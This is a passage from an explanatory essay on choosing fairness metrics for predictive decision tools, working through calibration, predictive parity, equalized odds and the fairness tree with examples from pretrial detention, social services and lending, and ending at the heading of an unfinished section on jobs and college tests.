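*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) offers a simpler fix, which is to infer discrimination only when the benchmark test and the outcome test agree. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which adapts this rule to study peer review, notes that it is valid under the monotone likelihood ratio property. This roughly means that the ratio between the two groups' numbers must keep moving in one direction as risk rises. The red and blue drivers show why this condition matters. Red drivers are searched more often and have the lower hit rate, so both tests suggest bias against them. Both tests are wrong if the bar for searching is actually lower for blue drivers.

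### What happens when someone enforces the metric?

Developers often get calibration without trying. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves a limit on how far a score can be from calibration and sufficiency. The limit tightens as the score gets closer to predicting as well as the best possible score based on people's features and group. A score that predicts almost as well as the best one must therefore be close to calibrated in each group.

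If we measure prediction error by squared distance, the excess error is the average squared distance between a person's score and the best estimate of their risk. The score's average miscalibration is at most the square root of that excess, so an excess of 0.0025 limits the average miscalibration to 0.05. In the example with unlabeled coins, the score of 0.2 is off by 0.1 in both rooms, so the excess error is 0.01.

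Good calibration is therefore mostly a sign that the model fits the data and can pick up differences between the groups. It isn't evidence that the developer took steps to make the model fair, or that the scores are informative. The lender who gave every recent immigrant a 70% chance of repaying had calibrated scores, but they couldn't distinguish the immigrants who would repay from those who wouldn't.

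Predictive parity, by contrast, can fail even when scores are calibrated, so a regulator might want to impose it. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked out how a decision-maker who wants to maximize profit, or some other measure of utility, would respond. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a lender earns 7 units on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 3 on a default. It has 100 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B:

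| | A: stronger applicants | A: weaker applicants | B: stronger applicants | B: weaker applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of repaying | 90% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Expected profit per loan | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Best policy with no constraint | lend | lend | lend | lend |
| Best policy under predictive parity | refuse | lend | lend | lend |

Without a constraint, the lender approves everyone and expects to earn 2,400 units. But 70% of A's borrowers repay and only 50% of B's, which violates predictive parity. The lender could raise B's rate by refusing B's weaker applicants, but there are 500 of them and each is worth 1 unit. It loses less by lowering A's rate. To do this, it refuses the 50 best applicants in either group, who are all in A and have a 90% chance of repaying, while still lending to people in A with a 50% chance. Half the borrowers in each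 group then repay, which satisfies predictive parity, and the expected profit falls to 2,100 units.

Baumann and colleagues prove that a lender can end up rejecting a group's strongest applicants whenever the shared predictive value is below that group's base rate. As long as loans at that predictive value are profitable on average, the lender wants to make as many as possible. If a group's average is above the target, the lender brings it down by keeping the weakest applicants and dropping the strongest. In one of their simulations, the base rate is 60% in the smaller group and 39% in the larger, and the best policy approves members of the smaller group only if their chance of repaying is *below* 84%.

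Milder cases can also hurt the group the metric was supposed to help. When the two groups in the simulation are the same size, the best policy raises the cut-off for the group with the lower base rate from 30% to 44% and lowers the other group's cut-off to 8%.

Baumann and colleagues found something similar with a model trained on ProPublica's data. They considered a court that thinks releasing someone who reoffends is much worse than detaining someone needlessly, so it detains anyone with at least a 15% risk of reoffending. The positive predictive value is then 42% for white detainees and 50% for non-white detainees. To equalize these at 49%, the court would have to raise the cut-off to 27% for white defendants and lower it to 5% for non-white defendants, nearly all of whom would be detained. A court with the opposite priorities would use a cut-off of 85% for everyone, and the same model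 would have a positive predictive value of 92% in both groups. Whether decisions satisfy predictive parity can depend as much on the cut-off as on the model.

Requiring full sufficiency doesn't solve the problem. Baumann and colleagues prove that, where a solution exists, the best policy is unfair within every group except one, because it selects some people over others in their group who have a higher chance of Y = 1, possibly by lottery.

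A regulator could try to prevent such results by also requiring lenders to approve stronger applicants before weaker ones within each group. In the example, at least 70% of A's borrowers would then repay, but at most 60% of B's would. The lender could satisfy both rules only by refusing everyone in one of the groups.

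## How does it matter who bears the cost of a mistake?

A needless detention harms the detainee, while a loan that ends in default harms both the lender and the borrower. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Framing the AI Fairness Question?* applies the same reasoning to a university that predicts which students will graduate. If a student who was predicted to graduate drops out, the university's graduation rate falls, while a student wrongly predicted to drop out may lose an opportunity. Several writers have based rules for choosing a metric on who is harmed by a mistake.

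### Punishment or help

A widely copied practical rule comes from *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper about free auditing software of the same name. Data scientists and policymakers who tried the software complained that it gave them many metrics but no way to connect them to their own problem. The team therefore worked with policymakers on the *fairness tree*, a flow chart for choosing a metric based on whether decisions made from the predictions will help people or hurt them. If the decisions could hurt people, the auditor should look at false positives, the people who are hurt without good reason. If the decisions mostly help, the auditor should look at false negatives, the people who needed help and didn't get it. Saleiro and colleagues argue that giving people help they don't need does them no harm.

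This settles which mistakes to count. But each kind of mistake has two natural denominators:

| | Among people with the same decision | Among people with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment: count needless punishments | out of everyone punished (false discovery rate) | out of everyone who did not warrant punishment (false positive rate) |
| Help: count people who missed out | out of everyone who got no help (false omission rate) | out of everyone who needed help (false negative rate) |

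An auditor most concerned about the people in jail would use the false discovery rate, while one most concerned about everyone who would have stayed out of trouble would use the false positive rate. *Case Study* (2020), which describes a program in Los Angeles, has a similar chart that adds a third denominator, the whole group.

In the COMPAS dispute, whether the tool passes depends on this second choice. *Bias and Fairness*, a notebook that accompanies a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, runs Aequitas on ProPublica's data. For each metric, Aequitas divides the rate for Black defendants by the rate for white defendants, and COMPAS passes if the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25. It passes on the false discovery rate, at 0.91, and fails on the false positive rate, at 1.9. Both are metrics for punishments. ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore agree that a higher-risk label is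 a punishment and that needless punishment is the mistake to worry about, and still disagree about whether the tool is fair.

Asking who bears the cost doesn't resolve this disagreement. The Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly labeled higher-risk bear the same cost whichever denominator an auditor uses. An auditor can choose the numerator by considering the cost of a mistake, but choosing the denominator requires a view about which people have equal claims, and the tree leaves that to the user. An adaptation by the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore includes the question "Whose impact are you more concerned about?" and offers answers such as qualified people who miss an opportunity. Such an answer identifies one cell of the two-by-two table, but the auditor could still divide that cell by either of two denominators. In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, an online pilot of the tree, Cheng tells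 users who can't answer a question to follow both branches and pick whichever definition they like better.

It can also be difficult to answer the first question, whether a decision helps or hurts. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that predicts which police officers will have a harmful encounter with the public. The department offers those officers training or counseling, which they might see as support or as a reprimand, and the audit checks both the false discovery rate and the false omission rate. A child protection investigation may rescue a child and also be an ordeal for an innocent parent. In an exercise about such investigations in *Fairness Tree Workshop* (Cheng, Ghani and Rodolfa, 2023), participants answer the tree's questions from the point of view of each affected group in turn, to find out where the groups' priorities conflict.

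*Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (Leben, 2020) raises two further objections. The first is that the tree leaves out false negatives when the decision is a punishment, so a court could mistakenly release a much larger share of dangerous white prisoners than of dangerous Black ones and still pass the tree's test. The second is that the tree covers only harm to the person the decision is about. Releasing a dangerous prisoner may not harm the prisoner, but it harms the public.

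### A program with 150 places

The tree's advice can also fail when help is scarce. The Los Angeles City Attorney's office wanted to prepare social service plans for people who were likely to return on a new charge, but had staff for only about 150 plans. *Case Study* describes a model that ranked 415,614 people by their risk of a new case or jail booking within six months. Overall, 18,374 people (4.4%) had a new case or booking in that time, compared with 109 (73%) of the 150 people ranked as highest risk.

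The office would use a plan only if the person came back, so a false positive wasted staff time but hurt no one. The people with reason to complain were those who came back and had no plan waiting. The tree therefore leads to the false omission rate or the false negative rate, but neither is very useful with 150 places.

With no program, the false omission rate would have been the base rate, 4.42%. Picking out 109 of the people who came back lowered it to 4.40%. Any gap between groups in this rate is almost entirely a gap in base rates, which the program is too small to offset. Saleiro and colleagues audited what appears to be the same program and chose this metric anyway. They found a false omission rate of 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people. Their figures imply that the data covered about 90,000 African Americans, so closing the gap would have taken nearly 2,000 places,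 all for African Americans who were going to come back.

The false negative rate is above 99% overall, so the ratio between two groups' rates is always close to 1. Suppose the program reached 0.8% of the people who came back in one group and 0.4% in another. The false negative rates would be 99.2% and 99.6%, which looks like parity, although those in the first group were twice as likely to get help. *Case Study* therefore compares the complement, the true positive rate (recall).

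The choice of metric changed which group seemed worst off. African Americans fared worst on the false omission rate. Black and white people fared about equally on recall, while Hispanic people were considerably underrepresented. However, the two papers may have audited different versions of the model. When a program can reach only a few of the people who need it, recall is the better metric because it shows whether the program gives out its places in proportion to need.

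All of this assumes that a plan helps. *Case Study* calls for regular tests of that assumption and a new ethical review if it proves wrong. For instance, if having a plan on file led prosecutors to treat people more harshly, the program would belong on the punishment side of the tree.

### Equal claims, equal expectations

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a principle for choosing the denominator. It applies to procedures whose intended result we can define in advance but can't reliably achieve. A criminal trial, for example, is meant to convict all the guilty and nobody else. Such procedures will sometimes treat people with equal claims unequally, which is acceptable under the principle as long as the bad luck doesn't fall more heavily on one social group.

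The principle uses three variables:

- J, the justifier, is whatever makes it just for one person to get more than another, such as need or contribution.
- U is the advantage or disadvantage that the procedure hands out.
- G is a group, such as a race or gender, that affects how people treat each other in many areas of life but doesn't itself justify inequality.

People with the same J must have the same expectation of U, whatever their group. Writing E for an average, this means that for every value *j* and every pair of groups *g* and *h*,

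E(U | J = *j*, G = *g*) = E(U | J = *j*, G = *h*)

Both families of metrics follow by substitution. Suppose first that the actual outcome is what justifies unequal treatment (J = Y) and that the decision is the advantage (U = D). Since D is either 0 or 1, its average is the probability that it is 1, so the principle becomes

P(D = 1 | Y = *y*, G = *g*) = P(D = 1 | Y = *y*, G = *h*)

This is equalized odds, with equal true positive rates for *y* = 1 and equal false positive rates for *y* = 0.

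Now suppose that the decision is the justifier (J = D) and the outcome is the advantage (U = Y). The principle becomes

P(Y = 1 | D = *d*, G = *g*) = P(Y = 1 | D = *d*, G = *h*)

This is sufficiency, with equal positive predictive values for *d* = 1 and equal false omission rates for *d* = 0.

Loi and colleagues illustrate equalized odds with a city that offers cash to keep children in school. They assume that a payment is just if, and only if, the child would otherwise leave early. Y = 1 means that the child would leave without a payment, and D = 1 means that the city pays. Suppose half of the Black children and a fifth of the white children would leave, and the city pays 80% of the children who would leave and 20% of the rest, whatever their race. These are the rates from the first court example, so the city satisfies equalized odds but not sufficiency. Of the children who are paid, 50%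 of the white children and 80% of the Black children need the money. Of those who get nothing, 6% of the white children and 20% of the Black children leave school.

A critic could say that this city is more generous to white children. Loi and colleagues accept that the result is counterintuitive, but reply that violating either metric is somewhat counterintuitive and that the principle at least gives a reason for accepting one result over the other. This is a fair reply to someone who agrees that only need matters here. Unlike Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity, however, the principle also requires the city to treat the groups equally among children who would have stayed in school anyway, because it counts an unnecessary payment as a benefit that the groups must have equal chances of receiving.

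The restriction to socially important groups explains why Hedden's rooms are not a counterexample. People born on odd dates may do worse than equally deserving people born on even dates, and the procedure can still be fair, because nobody's place in society depends on whether their birth date is odd or even. Suppose instead that courts convicted 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men. Loi and colleagues think this would seem unfair even to people who knew that race wasn't the cause. They appeal to intuition here and don't try to prove that inequality between groups matters in itself, so someone who agrees with Long that such a gap is only a symptom has no new reason to change their mind.

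### When the decision creates the claim

To illustrate J = D, Loi and colleagues imagine a company that lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars. After ten hours of solo driving, the company estimates each client's risk of a fatal crash and recommends either racing or not racing. The case resembles Hertweck and Heitz's warning about a rented Ferrari. The advantage is survival, so U = Y. Loi and colleagues follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that someone who races despite a warning has a weaker complaint if they crash, so a client's claim to survival depends on the recommendation. The principle then requires sufficiency. Among clients encouraged to race, men and women should be equally likely to survive, and the same applies among clients who race against the company's advice.

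The authors admit that they chose this theory of justice to fit the metric, and that it leaves out both the fun of racing and any injury short of death. Insurance, which they mention in a note, is a more convincing case. People who pay the same premium have an equal claim to benefits from the insurer. If men and women both pay $500, and the insurer expects to pay out $400 per man and $250 per woman, the women are getting less for their money.

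The racer has relied on the decision and the policyholder has paid for it, but a detainee has done neither. To derive sufficiency for detention, we would have to say that the court's order itself justifies treating detainees worse than other people, when the audit is meant to find out whether those orders were justified. It is also unclear how Y could be the advantage, because a court hands out freedom or detention.

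### Putting values on the outcomes

How much a borrower benefits depends on both the decision and the outcome, because a loan helps someone who repays it and can ruin someone who doesn't. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by having an auditor give each of the four combinations of decision and outcome a value for the person concerned. The auditor also decides who has an equal claim, and compares the groups' average values among those people.

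Suppose a repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower, a default −1 and a refusal 0. If a share *p* of a group's borrowers repay, the average value per borrower is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. With predictive values of 90% in group A and 70% in group B, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4. The averages can be equal only if the predictive values are equal.

Among applicants who would repay, each approval is worth +1 and each refusal 0, so the average value is the true positive rate. If the lender approves 80% of these applicants in each group, both averages are 0.8. The lender could therefore be fair to the applicants who would repay but unfair to the people it lends to.

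Each standard metric follows from equal averages on two conditions. The values must be the same in both groups, and certain values must differ from each other:

| People with an equal claim | Values that must differ | Resulting metric |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | getting a loan and being refused | equal true positive rates |
| Applicants who would default | getting a loan and being refused | equal false positive rates |
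| People who got loans | repaying and defaulting | equal positive predictive values |
| People who were refused | would have repaid and would have defaulted | equal false omission rates |

The loan example does not meet the condition in the last row. Every refusal is worth 0, so the average value among refused applicants is 0 in both groups, whatever the false omission rates are. These values therefore support predictive parity but not full sufficiency. To support sufficiency, we would have to count a refusal as worse for someone who would have repaid, perhaps because they didn't deserve to be refused.

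The condition that values be the same in both groups often fails. Baumann and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's observation that the same resource doesn't give everyone the same opportunities. Similarly, the same loss can hurt some people more than others. Suppose default costs borrowers in A 1 unit but costs borrowers in B 3 units, because they have no savings. If 90% of borrowers in each group repay, the average value is 0.8 in A (0.9 − 0.1) and 0.6 in B (0.9 − 0.3). Predictive parity holds, but B's borrowers are worse off.

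To raise B's average to 0.8, the lender would need 95% of B's borrowers to repay (0.95 − 0.15), so it would probably have to use a stricter cut-off for B, the group without savings. That would make outcomes fairer among borrowers, but it might exclude an applicant from B with an 80% chance of repaying, who can expect to gain 0.2 from a loan (0.8 − 0.6).

Equal opportunity still gives both groups the same average benefit after this change, because it compares only applicants who would repay. Equal false positive rates leave the groups with different average losses. If the lender approves 20% of the applicants who would default in each group, those applicants lose an average of 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B. Equal opportunity no longer equalizes the average benefit when a *refusal* hurts one group more. Suppose refused applicants from B turn to payday lenders and lose 0.5 each. If the lender approves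 80% of the applicants who would repay in both groups, their average benefit is 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B.

An auditor who suspects that the same mistake hurts one group more should therefore check which of the four values differs between groups. A difference in the harm from default undermines predictive parity and equal false positive rates, while a difference in the harm from refusing good applicants undermines equal opportunity.

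### Acting on a prediction about yourself

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) use the same kind of values to argue that the right metric can depend on who acts on the prediction.

In their first example, Ann and Bob use a service that scores films by how likely they are to enjoy them. Watching a film they like is worth +1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If they have probability *p* of liking a film, watching it is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so they should watch it if *p* is above 0.5. The service's scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob can make two mistakes that Ann doesn't. If he has a 40% chance of liking a film but its score is 0.6, he watches it and loses 0.2 on average. If he has a 60% chance of liking it but its score is 0.4, he skips it and misses an average gain of 0.2.

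A wrong score doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the score is 0.9 and the true chance is 70%, Bob is still right to watch. But a man with a book worth 0.5 should watch only if the chance is above 75%, so the score of 0.9 would lead him to watch when he should read. Loi and Heitz conclude that uncalibrated scores will almost always leave men worse off than women on average. They count this as discrimination under a definition by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. One of its conditions is that acts of that type make members of a social group worse off than others.

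Equal error rates wouldn't protect the men. Suppose men and women watch equal shares of the films they should have skipped, but the men had a 10% chance of liking each one they watched and the women had a 40% chance. On average, a man then loses 0.8 from each mistake and a woman loses 0.2.

Loi and Heitz's second example is a judge who decides which prisoners to parole. They count one unit of harm for each prisoner who stays in prison but would not have reoffended, and no harm in any other case. The average harm among prisoners who would not reoffend is then the false positive rate. (They code the variables the other way around and call it the false negative rate.) If that rate is the same for men and women, Loi and Heitz see no discrimination because neither group is worse off, even if a high-risk label means a different chance of reoffending for each group.

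The contrast is useful, but the second example covers only labels that come from calibrated scores with a different cut-off for each sex. If the judge relied on scores that were wrong for one group, the result could be different, as it was for the Black defendants in Long's example of a judge who misread their scores. Calibrated scores can therefore matter to people even when someone else makes the decision.

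The second example also averages separately over prisoners who would reoffend and those who would not. Loi and Heitz note that without this separation, equal error rates no longer guarantee equal harm. In the first court example, the error rates are equal, but needless detention causes 0.10 units of harm per member of A and 0.16 per member of B. We can call the groups equally well off only if we have already decided that people with the same outcome are the right people to compare.

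### Other ways to match metrics to principles

Hoda Heidari, who helped write *Fair equality of chances*, proposed an earlier mapping with other colleagues in 2019. As Baumann and colleagues describe it, that framework subtracts the utility a person's effort has earned from the utility they receive, then evaluates how the undeserved remainder is distributed. It too can unify the standard parity metrics. Loi and colleagues object that it treats accountability as the only justification for inequality. That leaves no obvious place for need. A child at risk of leaving school hasn't earned a payment through effort, but the risk is still a good reason to give the child the money.

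Leben instead matches different metrics to different moral principles, using an invented example of 600 white and 200 Black prisoners:

| | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 70% |
| Share labeled high-risk | 50% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 90% |
| False omission rate | 7% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 7% | 36% |

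He considers five principles:

- *Intent* holds designers responsible for the labels they set out to assign, and treats unequal error rates as side effects. It supports statistical parity and equal predictive values.
- *Compensation* protects the people whom a decision makes worse off. This is the principle Leben finds in Aequitas.
- The *libertarian* principle requires only that a tool not enlarge the inequality that was there before, so error rates may differ by as much as base rates do.
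- *Desert* requires equal treatment of people who are equal in what they are responsible for. It could support equal opportunity, or a comparison between prisoners with the same number of prior convictions.
- *Consequentialism* adds up the benefits and harms to everyone, including the public.

Leben's principle of intent can be used both to defend the tool and to criticize it. He uses the 90% predictive values to show how someone like Northpointe could defend the tool on grounds of intent. But he also includes negative predictive values under that principle, and the tool does very badly on those, since half of the Black prisoners labeled low-risk reoffend.

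Leben's verbal statement of the libertarian principle and his formula for it lead to different conclusions about the false positive rates. The verbal statement compares the sizes of the gaps. The false positive rates differ by 7 points and the base rates by 22, so the gap in false positive rates is not unfair. The formula compares ratios. The false positive rate is 1.7 times as high for Black prisoners, while the base rate is only 1.4 times as high, so the tool is unfair. Under the formula, a tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would also be unfair, because Chouldechova's identity implies that its false positive rate would be 2.5 times as high for Black prisoners.

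Leben's last principle covers harms that the others leave out. He stipulates that each dangerous release does 400 units of harm to the public, while jailing a harmless prisoner does 200 to the prisoner and their family. The larger harm then falls on people the court isn't making decisions about, and neither kind of metric includes them. Fair equality of chances doesn't either, because it covers only people whom the decisions affect directly.

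### Does choosing the justifier assume the answer?

Under fair equality of chances, a dispute about metrics becomes a dispute about J. With detention as the disadvantage that the court hands out, there are at least four candidates:

| What could justify detaining one person and releasing another | What the principle then requires |
|---|---|
| Whether they would be rearrested | equalized odds |
| Their risk, given the evidence | equal detention rates among people with the same risk, which a single cut-off achieves |
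| Their past conduct | equal detention rates among people with the same record |
| Nothing a court can know before trial | equal detention rates for the groups as a whole |

Hardt and colleagues' metric corresponds to the first row, and Long's argument that equally risky people should get equal treatment corresponds to the second. Sufficiency doesn't appear in the table. Neither side has to change its position, because someone who rejects equalized odds will also reject the first row. They will say that a court can't see whether a defendant would be rearrested, so that fact can't justify anything the court does.

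A fact that nobody in the courtroom can check may still determine what a defendant is owed. The purpose of a trial is to convict guilty people, and strong evidence is only a means to that end. If a jury convicts an innocent person on strong evidence, the result is unjust, even though the jurors may be blameless. Need works the same way, since a child who needs help to stay in school has a claim to it whether or not city officials can tell.

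The answer is weaker for rearrest, because a defendant who would be rearrested hasn't yet done anything to lose their claim to freedom, and many people doubt that a future offense can justify jailing someone now. The answer is also disputable for lending. Baumann and colleagues point out that equal opportunity assumes only applicants who would repay have a claim that counts, so the lender can ignore what happens to borrowers who default.

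Sometimes people can agree on J before anyone calculates a metric. If a city council votes for cash payments to children who would otherwise leave school, J follows from the program's purpose, and a critic of equalized odds would have to explain why that purpose is wrong. A bank's purpose is to make a profit, which by itself gives no applicant a claim to a loan, so the auditor has to find J elsewhere, perhaps in a law or in a wider view of who should have access to credit.

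Even if people agree on J, the data may not record it. If arrest records are biased in the way Hellman describes, people with the same recorded Y may not have equal claims. Loi and colleagues concede that their conditions may rarely hold in practice, and that the principle may usually support neither equalized odds nor sufficiency. But an auditor who applies the principle must say what justifies unequal treatment and what counts as an advantage. A company that had to answer both questions before seeing its error rates and predictive values would find it harder to do the "fairness shopping" that Hinsch feared.

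## How has the choice been argued in courts, lending, selection and medicine?

In pretrial detention, the two kinds of mistake hurt different people, while in medicine both often hurt the patient. Partly for this reason, some writers who reject a metric for bail take it seriously for medical tests.

### Pretrial detention

A court that detains someone needlessly takes away their time and can also hurt their case. Bushway, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Criminal Court Outcomes*, cite studies finding that release before trial makes a conviction less likely. Released defendants can work with their lawyers more easily, while some of those in jail may plead guilty just to get out sooner. The victims of mistaken releases often come from the same communities as the defendants. Bushway and colleagues note that victimization rates have historically been higher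 in minority communities, so courts can harm those communities by being too lenient as well as too harsh.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment with a pretrial risk assessment. It reports a consensus that, because defendants awaiting trial have not been found guilty, courts should avoid jailing them unless the risk of releasing them is high enough.

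Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, express "high enough" as a number. Let *p* be a defendant's risk of committing a violent crime if released, and let *c* be the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If *c* is 0.25, detaining four people is as bad as one violent crime. The average net benefit of detaining a defendant is *p* − *c*, so the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk is above *c*, whatever their race. This policy is also arguably fair, since it holds everyone to the same standard.

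To estimate what other kinds of fairness would cost, they used ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They built a new risk model that didn't use race and compared several rules, each of which detained 30% of defendants. With a single cut-off, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. Equalizing any of these rates meant detaining some lower-risk people in place of higher-risk people:

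| What the court equalizes | Share of detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If the court applied the first rule to all 3,377 defendants, it would detain about 1,013 people, including about 140 whom a single cut-off would release. All 140 would be white, because the court can equalize the false positive rates only by lowering the cut-off for white defendants and raising it for Black defendants. It would release an equal number of higher-risk Black defendants instead.

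The 7% figure depends on keeping the number of detainees fixed. A county could also equalize the rates by releasing more Black defendants and detaining no additional white ones. This would spare the 140 people but lead to more crime, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on *c*. The calculation also treats every detention as equally harmful, but Bushway and colleagues' discussion of bail suggests otherwise. In one of their examples, a defendant who is almost certain to receive a two-year sentence loses little by being detained, because time already spent in jail will count toward the sentence. Another defendant faces a weak case that a judge will probably dismiss within weeks, so there will be no sentence to credit the time against.

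Aziz Huq, who co-wrote the paper, argues for counting a risk tool's effects on minority victims. This makes the 7% harder to interpret. If most violent crime happens within communities, the extra victims would be mostly Black, like the defendants who benefit from the change, but a comparison between Black and white defendants would show only the benefit and not the harm to victims.

American law does not settle which fairness metric to use. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use risk assessments at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016), but that ruling doesn't determine which metric a county should use. The law professor Sandra Mayson says in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the law gives no useful guidance on which kind of equality to put first, and she cites Huq's similar conclusion about constitutional law.

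#### How each check can miss discrimination

Using the same cut-off for everyone is fair only if the scores are fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants. Among both Black and white defendants, 20% would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk of at least 30%. The official uses prior arrests to divide Black defendants into people with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. These scores are calibrated, and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet all the detainees are Black. Comparing false positive rates would reveal the manipulation, because the rate for white defendants would be zero, but it would also flag an honest court whose groups differed in risk.

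Outcome-conditioned metrics have a loophole of their own if an auditor relies on what people actually did. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, point out that some people reoffend only if a judge releases them. Suppose each of two groups has 100 people like this and 100 "safe" people who would never reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people released | 80 | 40 |
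| Safe people detained | 20 | 60 |
| Others released, who then reoffend | 0 | 100 |
| Others detained, who therefore don't reoffend | 100 | 0 |
| Share released among everyone who did not reoffend | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The court appears to treat people who did not reoffend equally across the two groups, but it releases safe people in A twice as often as safe people in B. False positive rates based on what would happen *if the court released the person* reveal this difference, at 20% in A and 60% in B.

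Bushway and colleagues reject outcome-conditioned tests for bail, even if an auditor could observe all the outcomes. They judge a court by whether its decisions balance the costs of punishment against the benefits to society, valuing both the same way for every race. Even a court that did this perfectly would fail the tests if risk were distributed differently across groups. They add that it is a mistake to sort defendants by what they would do, because a defendant at a bail hearing is not yet "a violator" or "a non-violator", but a person who will respond to whatever happens after release.

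The point about agency is weaker than it seems, because a false positive rate can be meaningful even if nothing about the defendant's future is settled. An auditor can count someone with a 60% risk as 0.6 of a person who would be rearrested and 0.4 of a person who would not, and calculate the rate from these fractions. This does not solve the problem of different distributions of risk, which is the stronger objection.

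In law, a practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a group without explicitly treating its members differently. Arnold and colleagues proposed testing for disparate impact in New York City's bail decisions by comparing release rates among people with the same potential outcome. Bushway and colleagues predict that a plaintiff who relied on this test would lose. They argue that courts in employment cases have compared applicants who looked equally productive when they applied, so courts in bail cases would compare defendants with the same expected risk.

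#### What counts as the decision, and what it does

An auditor also has to define the decision. Many judges set a bail amount, and the defendant goes home only if they can pay it. In Chicago between 2011 and 2017, someone with bail of $5,000 had to put up only $500. Bushway and colleagues estimate that 72% of non-Black men with this bail left jail within ten days, compared with 54% of similar Black men. These men all received the same decision if it is defined as the bail amount, but Black men fared much worse if it is defined as whether the person stays in jail. Bushway and colleagues consider cash bail a larger problem than biased judges, and they found no good evidence that wealthier defendants are safer to release.

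Mayson thinks the main problem is predicting the future from an unequal past, rather than the choice of metric. If an event such as arrest happened more often to Black people in the past, any accurate method will predict it more often for Black people in the future, whether a judge or an algorithm makes the prediction. She opposes equalizing the predictions because the adjusted scores would no longer reflect anyone's risk. If arrest data don't fairly represent serious crime, she argues, courts should not use them to justify detention at all. If the data are sound, she thinks officials should respond to risk with support wherever they can.

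Under this proposal, a false positive would be someone who received help they didn't need, so the higher false positive rate for Black defendants would mostly be a cost to the public budget. The proposal can't replace every detention, though. For defendants whom a court still considers too dangerous to release, someone has to decide how much risk is too much and whether unequal error rates matter.

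### Lending

Equal opportunity protects applicants who would repay, but it doesn't limit loans to people who will default and may be worse off for borrowing. Critics worry that a lender trying to satisfy the metric will make harmful loans to the group the metric was supposed to help.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies this possibility by following what happens to borrowers' credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. In the paper's simulation with American credit data, repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. A borrower with probability *p* of repaying therefore expects a change of

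75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

This is positive when *p* is above two-thirds. If the lender needs an 82% chance of repayment to break even, as Hardt and colleagues assumed, there is a range in which a loan costs the lender money but helps the borrower:

| Borrower's chance of repaying | Result for the lender | Expected change in the borrower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | profit | +52.5 |
| 75% | loss | +18.75 |
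| 50% | loss | −37.5 |

A fairness metric raises a group's average credit score if it leads the lender to approve more members with a 75% chance of repaying. It lowers the average if the extra loans go to people with a 50% chance, whom a lender interested only in profit would reject. Liu and colleagues show that equal opportunity and statistical parity can each have either effect, depending on how the chances of repaying are distributed within the group. Both metrics do better if the lender's data underestimate the disadvantaged group's chances of repaying, since some applicants who look too risky are then good borrowers.

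The average credit score is a narrow measure of a borrower's welfare because it leaves out what the loan paid for. Someone with an even chance of repaying may still want the loan. An auditor who refuses to count that loan as a benefit is overruling the applicant, and a forecast of the applicant's credit score is not enough to justify that.

Blandin and Kash tested how much the values placed on outcomes can matter. They used a standard set of 1,000 German loan records that includes a list of costs. Refusing a good borrower costs 1 unit, lending to a bad one costs 5, and a correct decision costs nothing. A lender who accepts these costs should lend only to applicants with more than a five-in-six (83%) chance of repaying.

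The researchers compared two decision trees, which classify applicants through a series of questions, and two support vector machines, which separate good risks from bad ones with a mathematical boundary. For one model of each type, they adjusted the data to make men's and women's records look more alike. The support vector machines did better on accuracy and on how equally they treated men and women under statistical parity or equal opportunity, but the decision trees did better on cost. A lender who cared about cost therefore seemed to have to choose between efficiency and fairness.

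The conflict disappeared when Blandin and Kash also changed the fairness measure, comparing the shares of men and women who didn't end up with a loan they couldn't repay. The decision trees then did better on both cost and fairness. They made more mistakes overall but fewer expensive ones, and they spread the defaults more evenly between men and women.

This shows that the metrics can rank models differently once defaults count for more than refusals, but not that the decision trees were fair to creditworthy applicants. The new measure counts refusal as acceptable even for someone who would have repaid, so a lender who refused everyone would get a perfect score. It also assumes that applicants and the lender value the results the same way. An applicant who needs the money may consider refusal much worse than the bank does, which would lower the cut-off.

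### Tests for jobs and colleges

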